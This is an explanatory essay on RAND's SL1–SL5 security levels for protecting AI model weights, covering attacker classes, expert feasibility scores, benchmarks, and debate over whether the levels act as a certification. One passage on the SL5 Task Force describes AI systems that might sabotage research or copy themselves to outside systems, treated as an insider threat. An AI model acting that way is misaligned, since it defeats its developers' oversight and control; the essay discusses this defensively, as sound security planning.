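# Security levels for AI model weights as a shared vocabulary and planning benchmark, not a certification

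## How the RAND security levels for AI model weights are built

The RAND security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade how well an advanced AI model's weights are protected against theft. Weights are the learned numbers that encode what the model can do. A system at each level should be able to stop a given class of attacker, from hobbyist hackers at SL1 to the best-resourced state operations at SL5. A team led by Sella Nevo at RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, proposed the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

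Companies and regulators have since started using the levels. Critics object that five grades imply more precision than the evidence supports, and that developers will tick off the listed measures and mistake that for security. RAND and supporters of the levels reply that they were meant as a common language, a planning aid and a guide to spending, never as a pass-fail certificate. The strength of that reply depends partly on how RAND built the levels.

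### What a thief would gain

Developers train a model by running it over enormous amounts of data and adjusting its numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

Model weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive and using it is cheap. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) with a finished model costs less than half a cent. In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo concluded that stealing the weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably more counting talent and infrastructure. The thief still needs computing power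 and the model's architecture, the structure the developer fixes before training, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

RAND also had a practical reason to focus on weights. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and any of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere. Weights run to terabytes, and most people who use them don't need to read the whole file, so a developer has a realistic chance of keeping them from leaking. But the developer can't simply store them offline, because paying customers expect the model to be available at all hours. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked and could not be recovered.

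The levels cover only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. RAND left out the protection of training data and source code, sabotage of models, and misuse by ordinary customers. It also left out models whose developers publish the weights, since guarding a copy would not keep them secret. It took no position on which models deserve protection.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND first built a scale of attackers, then based the security levels on it. The scale sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money, infrastructure and access behind them.

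| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets |
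| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; an insider has far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
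| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The numbers are benchmarks for capability. An operation belongs to OC4 if it is about as capable as 100 such people with a year and $10 million, or somewhat less capable, regardless of its actual staff size. The names are only illustrations, and RAND gives the definition priority when the two conflict.

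The scale grades individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. A skilled criminal group counts as OC2 when it makes a low-effort attempt on a minor target, and may count as OC3 when it concentrates on one target. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. How much a given state wants a developer's model therefore matters as much as whether that state is hostile.

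RAND describes the classes as thresholds along a continuum. These are unevenly spaced, with the budget ceiling rising tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND meant each class to have all the capacities of the classes below it, but OC3 fits this awkwardly because it includes both well-funded outside gangs without access and lone employees with access but little money. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap.

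### The five levels and their hedges

Each security level has a one-sentence definition that gives the result a system at that level should achieve against the matching class of attackers.

- SL1: a system that "can likely thwart" amateur attempts (OC1).
- SL2: a system that "can likely thwart most" professional opportunistic efforts, where the attacker makes a moderate effort or picks no particular target (OC2).
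- SL3: a system that "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3).
- SL4: a system that "can likely thwart most" of the routine operations that state-backed groups and intelligence agencies run (OC4).
- SL5: a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5).

The definitions of SL1 to SL4 describe what a system will probably do, while the SL5 definition describes what someone could plausibly claim about it, which is a much weaker standard. RAND does not always keep this hedge. The same chapter of its 2024 report opens by summarizing SL5 as a system "protected from" the operations it covers, which is stronger than the definition. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. It has since published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for purpose-built facilities meant to attain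 it.

### From interviews to scores

The levels are based mainly on interviews with 32 experts: six government national-security specialists, six prominent figures from the information security industry, eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. (The report's conclusion gives the total as 31, but the breakdown adds up to 32.) Fourteen of the 32 worked for the companies whose systems the levels would describe, which brought in knowledge that outsiders lack but also gave those companies a large say in the scale's contents. The team also used academic papers, commercial security reports, official guidance and press accounts, mostly to check what the experts told them.

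From these sources the team compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, the distinct ways an attacker can get closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Four categories cover everyday digital security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are AI-specific weaknesses, hard-to-reach data and networks, physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence (recruiting, placing or coercing people). Physical access is the largest, with seven vectors. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported real cases that were not public.

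The experts then rated every vector for every attacker class, which makes 190 feasibility scores. As RAND defines the scale, a 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, a 2 for 20 to 40 per cent, a 3 for 40 to 60, a 4 for 60 to 80, and a 5 for anything above 80. Several assumptions sit behind each number:

- The score concerns a single operation against a single target.
- The target is an average technology company with about SL1 protection, unless the vector consists in beating some specific defence, in which case the target has that defence.
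- Success means getting closer to the weights, which may still be several steps short of stealing them.
- The attacker has to be willing as well as able, given the costs and risks.
- Where a class is mixed, as OC3 is, the score reflects its most capable member for that vector.

The RAND team collected first estimates, asked the experts to correct tentative scores, and then held workshops where the experts could debate them in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. RAND overrode the experts only when a claim contradicted documented cases.

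### The "above 1" rule and what it leaves out

The scores feed into the levels through a simple rule. A measure that defends against a given vector goes into the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Five rows of RAND's table, one for each level, show how this works:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Where the rule puts the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
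| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Candidate placement (an agent gets a job at the company) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Under the cut-off, a score of 1 counts as "likely infeasible", though it covers chances of success as high as one in five. That may be tolerable for one attempt, but RAND warns that the odds grow when many operations of the same class are likely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 per cent, well within the lowest band, ten attempts give a chance of about 65 per cent. Real attempts on one company are hardly independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows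 why a low score for one operation does not mean the company is safe from a whole class of attackers.

The rule accounts for only part of RAND's levels. Applying it mechanically to all 38 rows gives ten vectors that first matter at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. But RAND's list for SL5 is long, and most of it is unrelated to military takeover. The rule covers only the point at which a vector becomes feasible. It doesn't specify how much stronger a defence must become as an attacker's score rises from 2 to 5, and that increase accounts for most of the difference between the upper levels.

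RAND filled this gap with expert judgement. It revised the draft lists over repeated rounds of consultation to account for things no single vector captures, such as how measures interact and the need for several independent layers in case one fails. It sought compromises where the advice conflicted and says it followed no strict formula. The results sometimes depart from the rule. RAND scored "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" at 2 for amateurs, which should place the defence at SL1, but monitoring for stray copies of the weights first appears at SL2. RAND also requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, numbers that cannot be derived from the feasibility scores. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, where RAND relied most on their judgement.

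### Definition and benchmark

RAND calls the lists that came out of this process benchmarks. A level is defined by which attackers the system will probably stop, while its benchmark lists the concrete measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for stopping them. Each benchmark builds on those below it, so a developer at SL3 should also have every SL1 and SL2 measure in place. RAND wrote the benchmarks with five settings in mind: training, research, the developer's own internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organisation.

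At SL2, for example, a developer keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, has staff use hardware security keys for sensitive work, and brings in an accredited outside firm to test the system. Most of this is good corporate practice, done thoroughly. SL3 assumes that the attacker may be an employee, so staff can reach the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying harder, and the company runs a programme to detect insider threats. At SL5, the developer keeps all weights not in production use on a completely isolated network, and accepts hardware and software only from its own teams or from extremely reliable suppliers. RAND thought some SL5 measures still needed development and that a company would probably need help from the national security community to put them all in place.

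A company may meet the definition of SL3 by stopping OC3 attackers with controls that RAND never listed, and RAND accepts that the best arrangement for a particular organisation may differ from its benchmark. A company may also implement the whole benchmark and still fall short of the definition, because the routes to the weights are largely independent of one another, and excellent software security does not make up for a careless supplier. RAND expected to correct the benchmark's lists of controls, and it marked several AI-specific vectors, along with social engineering and password attacks, as liable to change very rapidly. If attackers improve, a system that met the definition of SL3 last year can fall short of it this year with the same controls.

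This makes "we are at SL3" ambiguous. An auditor could check the claim line by line if it refers to the benchmark, but if it refers to the definition, it is a prediction about how capable and often secretive attackers would fare, which needs a different kind of evidence. RAND acknowledges that judging which real systems conform is difficult and even controversial. It recommends the benchmark mainly for spotting a developer whose security consistently falls short of what experts expect at a level, rather than one that meets the same goal in a slightly different way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to research know-how, kept the split between definition and benchmark, and relabelled the original weight levels WSL1 to WSL5.

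### Standards, certifications and compliance regimes

Much of the disagreement over the levels involves the terms "standard", "certification" and "compliance regime", which people often use interchangeably. A standard is a published set of requirements, precise enough for different readers to agree on whether a product or organisation meets them. RAND's examples of narrow, prescriptive standards include FIPS 140-3, a US federal standard for cryptographic modules, and ISA/IEC 62443, a series for industrial control systems. A certification is a formal finding by an authorised assessor that a particular system meets a fixed set of requirements. A standard can exist for years without anyone certifying against it. A compliance regime adds the checks and penalties that make people follow the requirements. A later RAND study, drawing on cases from the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, identified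 four elements that such a regime needs: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement.

RAND states that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The description is accurate, because RAND wrote rough requirements, left them open to adaptation, appointed no assessor, and set no passing mark or penalty. Some individual entries, however, draw on schemes that do have these. The SL3 benchmark includes the future adoption of measures from Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a US Defense Department scheme, and the SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP High, a US federal security baseline for cloud services. A developer could therefore hold formal approval for parts of a level, although no certificate exists for the level as a whole.

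## What the authors say the levels are for

RAND wanted security teams at AI companies to use the levels when planning their defences, and policymakers to use them when dealing with those companies. The authors defend the levels mostly as advice to security teams, which those teams are free to ignore. Keeping the levels advisory is harder once policymakers use them, because policymakers can turn advice into rules.

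### The purpose in the authors' own words

Nevo told 80,000 Hours that people tend to ask whether a system is secure or insecure, although nothing is ever perfectly secure. He wanted to "lend some nuance to the discussion" by asking what a system needs to withstand attackers of a particular strength.

RAND's 2024 report also gave a public policy reason for the levels. RAND accepted that companies should build their own threat models, their accounts of who might attack them and how, because a company's security team knows things it can't responsibly share. But it worried that one team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company. Policymakers needed a way to engage with companies on security, "whether through regulation or voluntary commitments", and everyone involved needed a shared understanding of how much protection a given set of measures provides.

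By 2024 several AI companies had published voluntary policies that tied their safety measures to their models' capabilities and risks. These policies called for security in proportion to the risk, and often named the attackers a company should be able to stop. RAND found that the policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures, and it offered the levels as a "rough blueprint" for companies developing such policies further.

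RAND said the benchmarks were "for informational purposes only" and should inform a security team's decisions rather than supersede them. It added that the levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". A reader can learn roughly what SL4 would involve, but not whether a particular model needs it.

Dan Lahav and Nevo described more ambitious uses for the levels in *The AI Security Landscape*, a joint talk at the Paris AI Security Forum in 2025. Lahav, a co-author of the 2024 report, ran Pattern Labs, a security company that had worked on the report with RAND. Nevo said that companies could compare their own systems with the levels and choose good next steps from 167 recommended measures. He called it "no less" important that policymakers without technical expertise could now discuss the big questions. For example, a policymaker could tell a company that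 it was at SL3, broadly secure against everyone except states, and that it should perhaps go to SL5, the level it would need to be secure against China.

In Nevo's example, the policymaker both judges where the company stands and suggests the target. This doesn't contradict the 2024 report, which leaves those decisions open, because a framework that sets no target can still help someone else set one. But "informational" describes only how RAND offered the levels, not everything Nevo hoped people would do with them.

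### A level as the answer to a conditional question

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a RAND team that included Nevo, repeated the 2024 disclaimer almost word for word when they extended the levels to research know-how. They said they had the same goal as the 2024 report and called the framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They also explained more clearly that each level describes what an organisation would probably need to do if it wants to protect a particular piece of know-how from attackers of a particular capability. The organisation decides whether the know-how deserves protection and which attackers to worry about.

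A company could aim for different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its model weights and level 2 for its research know-how, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. The 2026 team chose not to rank the measures within a level, because the right order depends on a company's circumstances and the measures it already has. It described the framework as a starting point for calibrating security, not a permanent standard, and said its recommendations concerned companies' internal measures rather than regulation or industry-wide standards.

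Even on the conditional reading, outside pressure could make a level obligatory. The question posed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues covers an organisation that wishes to protect something "or is expected to", and that expectation could come from a regulator, a government customer or an investor. If a law required developers to protect certain weights against OC4 operations, RAND's SL4 benchmark would be an obvious guide to how to comply, even though RAND itself had required nothing.

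The 2026 team doesn't always keep to the conditional form either. For the two lowest levels it wrote that "the path forward is clear", because most organisations handling sensitive AI techniques could put the measures in place quickly. Here the team moves from describing the levels to recommending that organisations reach them, though the recommendation is uncontroversial because it concerns basic security practice.

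### Between flexible and prescriptive frameworks

RAND explained its design by comparing two existing kinds of security framework. The first kind is general and flexible, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers organisations of every sort. RAND observed that such frameworks have moved away from predefined levels and towards helping each organisation define its own requirements. A hospital and a bank can use the same framework and set different targets to suit their circumstances, but organisations can also reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker.

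Other frameworks can state their requirements more exactly because each covers a narrower type of system, and the systems it covers have more in common. RAND's examples include ISA/IEC 62443, FIPS 140-3 and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades protection against tampering in software production. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for SLSA Level 3 for all the software that a developer uses.

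RAND acknowledged that both flexible and prescriptive frameworks carry risks. An organisation can follow a flexible framework and remain insecure because the guidance is not concrete enough. A prescriptive framework can lead an organisation to focus on a predefined list instead of its particular needs. This second risk is very close to the critics' objection about box-ticking, and RAND described it in the chapter where it introduced the levels.

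RAND placed its benchmarks "closer to the prescriptive approach". That approach suits the protection of weights fairly well, since the frontier developers are guarding the same kind of asset, but it suits research know-how less well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decided against matching individual measures to types of know-how because the same training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in the memory of the people who developed it.

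RAND called the benchmarks close to prescriptive in 2024 and the extended framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" in 2026, but it used "prescriptive" in different senses. In 2024 RAND meant that its lists were specific, down to the number of independent security layers at each level. In 2026 the team meant that it wasn't telling anyone to adopt them.

However, the difference between these senses matters for the defence, because the danger RAND saw in prescriptive frameworks comes largely from their specificity. A team working through a detailed list may lose sight of its own weak points even if nobody has ordered it to use the list. Making the benchmarks voluntary reduces that danger, because the team can skip irrelevant items without penalty, but it doesn't remove it.

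### The argument and its premises

RAND never set its case out as a formal argument, but the 2024 report contains four premises:

- Companies left to themselves reach very different ideas of adequate security.
- People outside the companies bear part of the harm when someone steals the weights, so they need to be able to compare companies' security.
- Fixed levels make the comparison possible.
- Advisory benchmarks leave the judgement about particular measures with the security team.

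If all of these hold, outsiders get a common scale and companies keep the freedom to adapt.

RAND supports its premise that companies differ by reasoning about flexible frameworks, not by comparing companies' actual security plans. The best evidence for the premise is indirect, and comes from disagreement among the experts RAND consulted, many of whom worked at frontier AI companies. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on limiting authorised access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

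That dispute has large consequences. Nevo gave 80,000 Hours the example of a company where 50 employees can read and copy the weights, and the chief executive is 98 per cent confident that each one won't leak them. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one employee leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Two companies that settled the question of access differently could therefore face very different risks while each believed its security was adequate.

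The experts' views on physical security also seem to have depended on their backgrounds. Some of the traditional cybersecurity specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted doubted that advanced physical measures, such as acoustic dampening and shielded facilities, were necessary or worth the cost. Most of those with intelligence backgrounds thought these measures were essential against states. So a company's idea of adequate security may depend on the background of the people it hired to run it.

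These are disagreements among individuals, and companies might differ less than their staff do. The premise is most plausible for SL4 and SL5, where the experts disagreed most, so RAND had the least basis for a common scale.

RAND thought it reasonable, and perhaps beneficial, for organisations to set their own security targets when they are mainly responsible for their own economic well-being. But the victims of a dangerous model's theft may have no connection to the developer, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security. This argument seems right for models that could help someone cause serious harm, and is much less persuasive for a model whose theft would mainly cost the developer sales.

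Where the harm falls on people outside the company, those people have a reason to want a say in how much protection is enough, as well as a way to compare companies. RAND stopped short of that conclusion and left others to decide which outcomes to require. This is a sensible limit for a research organisation, but supporters can't easily justify the levels by citing this harm and then object that a binding target distorts their purpose, because the same harm is also the most natural argument for a binding target.

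A common scale works only if a level means much the same thing at each company. RAND encouraged companies to adapt the benchmarks to their circumstances, and each adaptation makes one company's "SL3" a slightly worse guide to another's. The defence of the levels is that they give security teams this freedom and let outsiders compare companies, but the freedom makes the comparisons less reliable.

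Counting a company's security measures won't solve this, because one neglected route to the weights can matter more than several missing minor measures. The levels can probably still distinguish a company with security like SL2 from one with security like SL4, but they are much less suited to ranking two companies that both claim SL3.

The weakest premise is that the judgement stays with the security team, because it states an intention without a mechanism for carrying it out. Under RAND's disclaimer, security teams may depart from the list, but the disclaimer binds nobody else. A mechanism could be a rule that an assessor must accept an alternative measure if the company can show that it stops the same attackers, but RAND appointed no assessor to whom such a rule could apply.

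The team can lose control of this judgement if a regulator writes SL3 into a rule, a large customer puts it in a contract, or an insurer makes it a condition of cover. Whoever checks compliance would then decide how much freedom the team keeps, and would have good reason to hold the team to the benchmark's list, which is much easier to check than the level's definition.

The same thing can happen inside a company with no regulator involved. Managers who control the budget may approve whatever is in the benchmark and refuse whatever isn't, even when the security team considers an unlisted measure more urgent. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a security team with the power not to compromise security for other stakeholders, which implies that teams don't always have that power. Leaving the judgement to the security team gives little protection if someone else in the company can overrule it.

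### Meeting a threshold without a certificate

RAND wrote in the conclusion to its 2024 report that its framework lets organisations assess whether they "roughly meet the threshold" of a level. This is in some tension with the disclaimers, because an organisation either reaches a threshold or doesn't, and a list of minimum measures for reaching it provides much of what a certification scheme needs. Such a scheme would also need an authorised assessor and a formal finding.

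The remark makes sense if it refers to a private check. For example, a company might compare its controls with the SL3 benchmark, find it has no programme for detecting insider threats, and decide to start one. Nobody outside the company relies on the result, so a rough answer is good enough, and a mistake leads only to some misdirected effort.

The difficulty starts when a company tells customers or regulators that it meets SL3, because the claim looks like a certificate but lacks the independent check that gives a certificate its value. Nevo's example of a policymaker who tells a company that it is at SL3 raises the same problem. The policymaker would have to rely on either the company's own assessment or an outside assessor, and an outside assessor who judges companies against a fixed level is already doing most of a certifier's work.

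Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used milder words in the equivalent passage in 2026. They wrote that organisations can use the framework to assess their security and see where they most need to invest, and they didn't mention a threshold. But they still described the benchmark for each level as its estimated minimum requirements, so a company can use the new lists to claim a level, as it could with the old ones.

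### What the authors intended, what people should do, and what people will do

Supporters who say the levels were never meant as a pass-fail certificate may be making a claim about what the authors intended, how people should use the levels, or how people will use them. They tend to treat these claims as the same, although evidence for one does little to support the others.

The disclaimers in both reports are good evidence that the authors intended the levels as a shared vocabulary and planning benchmark, not a certification. But RAND had regulation in mind from the start, so the authors didn't intend the levels solely as private advice to security teams.

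RAND has been less careful in its publicity. Its newsletter described the 2024 findings as a "first-of-its-kind playbook" for AI companies. The introduction to *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), a RAND interview with Nevo that appeared three days after the report on research know-how, credits his work on weights with having "set a standard for security now used in many frontier AI labs". "Standard" may only mean a good example, and RAND named no labs. But someone who read only the interview would come away thinking the levels are a formal standard, which is the impression the disclaimers were written to prevent.

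RAND's statement that it didn't write a compliance regime doesn't settle how people should use the levels, because the people who design a tool can be wrong about its best use. If the theft of a particular model could lead to mass casualties, a government might reasonably prefer a binding requirement, even with some box-ticking, to good advice that a company is free to ignore. Whether the government would be right depends on how much security the requirement would add and how much effort it would divert from more important work. RAND itself has since studied arrangements that include certification by an industry consortium.

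Some supporters already want the levels to do more than RAND claimed for them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that frontier AI organisations "should look to achieve" them, whereas RAND said only what achieving them would probably involve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have written the first revision of an SL5 standard, starting with requirements that companies must plan years in advance. Such work may be what is needed, since RAND said that its benchmarks were incomplete. But supporters who are writing an SL5 standard can't also defend the levels by saying that nobody should treat them as a standard.

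The relevant evidence for predicting how people will use the levels is what companies and governments have done with them so far, and how older schemes such as FIPS 140 fared once buyers and regulators began to rely on them. The authors' intentions are much weaker evidence, because RAND can't control how others use the levels once it has published them.

This is why the two sides often talk past each other. Critics predict that companies will tick off the list and stop thinking, while supporters who answer by quoting the disclaimer are describing how the list was meant to be used. Both can be right. The disclaimer has some practical value, because a security team can cite it when a manager wants to follow the benchmark against the team's judgement. It would help little against a regulator that had written the benchmark into a rule.

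## The levels as a common language

Using the levels as a vocabulary requires no regulator or assessor, so outsiders could start as soon as RAND published them. Forecasters, policy analysts and journalists have adopted the terms, and several have changed their meaning.

### From a list of controls to a claim about attackers

A company protects its weights with a long list of controls that govern who can log in to which server, how quickly data can leave a building and which suppliers the company trusts. Few outsiders could judge such a list, and the company can't safely publish it because it would help attackers find gaps. A security level summarises the list as the kinds of attacker it would probably stop.

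To assign a level, the security team looks at the routes to the weights, judges which class of operation its controls would probably stop, and reports the matching level. A minister who hears "SL3" can look it up and learn that a criminal gang would probably fail, while a foreign intelligence agency might well succeed. The minister can then ask whether that is acceptable without knowing how the controls work.

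The risk a weakness poses depends on the attacker. In the press release for its report on model weights, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software a model runs on, while the most capable states have more than an 80 per cent chance.

The levels also make sense to people with no security training. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, explained them to a conference audience three months before the full report came out. Almost everyone in the room had heard of AI safety levels, which tie safety measures to what a model can do, but far fewer knew about security levels. Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, said SL4 might be enough for a company that China wants to hack but that ranks 400th among China's priorities. His example mentions no security controls,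 yet it illustrates RAND's point that the scale grades operations, not the states behind them.

### Forecasts and policy proposals

AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had to estimate when a rival state could steal the leading American model. Dean (2025) used RAND's levels to build the timeline in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. Dean expects leading US companies to stay at level 2 until 2026 and reach level 3 that year. In the scenario, China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027, and a top-priority government effort then needs about twelve months to get from level 3 to level 5. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop, so Dean can use a forecast of companies' security levels to forecast theft.

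Dean also drew on anonymous polls at workshops, in which security professionals largely agreed that companies would need government help to implement SL5. The term let the pollsters ask about a very demanding level of protection in a short question, although respondents may not all have understood it the same way.

Policy writers use the levels to say how strict a requirement should be without drafting the requirement itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell the government how they protect their weights, and that the requirements become stricter as AI systems grow more capable. It gives RAND's levels as an example of these steps. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo makes the top level the goal of a national programme.

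*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a spring 2026 essay, discusses models that companies use only internally, some of which lack the safeguards of public versions. It proposes protecting the riskiest of these well enough to defeat at least OC4 operations. Like RAND's definitions, the proposal specifies the attacker but not the controls.

### Where outsiders place the leading developers

People also use the levels to estimate how secure the leading companies are now. The newest estimate appeared in late 2026, when the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Gupta summarises that report in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, and Daily Sabah carries Reuters' account of it in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

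| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish | February 2024 | Most labs between SL2 and SL3 | An "informed guess" by a former insider who had talked to RAND's authors |
| Dean | April 2025, describing December 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, Google possibly at level 3 | Own reasoning, mainly the assumption that about 1,000 employees could work with the weights |
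| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | July 2025 | No company meets SL3 | A brief statement next to RAND's definition |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Spring 2026 | Frontier companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3 | The author's judgement, with some detail from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report |
| Two unnamed people, in Daily Sabah | Late 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 | Unpublished security assessments |
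| Brianna Rosen, in Gupta | Late 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic "not even fully" at SL3 | Her study of the companies' security practices |

These estimates don't form a consistent series, so they aren't reliable evidence of slow progress towards SL3. Dean counts a company as level 3 only if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an OC3 attempt, whereas RAND's definition requires only that the system "can likely" stop one. Dean could therefore rate a company level 2 while another author rates it level 3 for the same security.

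None of the estimates comes with a published comparison of a company's controls against RAND's benchmark. Rosen's is probably the best supported, because she is a named former White House National Security Council official who has studied the companies. The two people behind the "at or just below" estimate are anonymous, and Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and it did not believe that any leading developer had reached the required level. State hackers are relevant to SL4 and SL5, but insiders belong to OC3, so the admission casts some doubt on SL3 as well. How much depends on whether Anthropic meant a disgruntled employee, whom SL3 should stop, or an agent placed by a foreign state, whom RAND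 expects only at OC4 and above.

The estimates do agree that no leading developer has reached SL4. Even *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the most favourable to OpenAI and Anthropic, credits Anthropic only with progress towards it. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on some systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits how fast data can leave, but enforces the limit in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware. This shared conclusion is more useful than any single figure because it holds under both Dean's strict test and RAND's looser one.

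People who repeat an estimate often drop its qualifications. An automatically generated summary of Ladish's talk turned his "informed guess" into the statement that most AI labs "are only at Security Level 2-3". Daily Sabah describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "classified" on a "widely accepted set of standards", which sounds much like a certification, though RAND says it did not design the levels as one. Gupta infers from "at or below Level 3" that the companies can deter cybercriminals, which would not follow if they were below Level 3.

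RAND's attacker classes have been distorted in the same way. RAND estimates more than 100 OC4 operations a year for each of the top states, but Dean's table gives "over 100 such operations executed per year globally". A reader of Dean's table would think these operations much rarer than RAND does, and might conclude that a company doesn't need SL4.

### Two versions of SL5

The differences are larger at SL5, because another group has adopted the term and written its own requirements. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) credit RAND with the term and describe the attackers in almost the same words as RAND's OC5. But they define SL5 as a security posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations,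 while RAND defines it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

Thiergart and colleagues omit "be claimed to" and "most", which makes their definition stricter than RAND's. Under RAND's wording, a company needs a plausible case that it would stop most such operations, so some could still succeed. Thiergart and colleagues don't explicitly allow for that. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, goes further and describes SL5, without qualification, as security "capable of withstanding" operations by the most capable states.

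The task force's SL5 covers much more than the theft of weights. Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect research and software, inputs that an attacker could use to corrupt a model, and outputs that a rival could use to train an imitation. They want to keep all these assets confidential and prevent attackers from tampering with them or putting them out of use. They also treat AI systems that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a kind of insider threat, although the first revision of their standard contains no measures specific to this threat.

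This wider scope suits the case the task force mainly has in mind, a company whose AI systems do most of its AI research. A hostile state could gain from sabotaging such a company without obtaining its weights. It also means that a company could meet RAND's SL5 but fail the task force's, if its weights were almost impossible to steal while a foreign agency could still corrupt its training data.

Two facilities could even meet the task force's own SL5 in different ways. Thiergart and colleagues base the construction requirements on whether a company worries only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also about sabotage, stolen research and AI systems acting on their own.

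RAND has widened the term too. Its 2024 report left out sabotage, but in August 2026 it described its proposed data centres for running trained models as "Security Level 5 facilities", and their design protects the integrity as well as the confidentiality of weights, algorithms and the data that passes through the model.

### Weight levels and insight levels

"SL4" on its own became ambiguous even within RAND when it extended the levels to research know-how in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore called the new insight levels ISL1 to ISL5 and the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5, keeping "SL" as the umbrella term. The two scales share attacker classes and the wording of their definitions, but they need different controls because a company can confine a file of weights to its servers but not a training technique.

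A company that guards its weights more strictly than its know-how might aim for WSL4 and ISL2. The reverse makes much less sense, because each insight level includes the measures of the corresponding weight level by default. One reason is that someone with the weights may be able to work out some of the techniques behind them.

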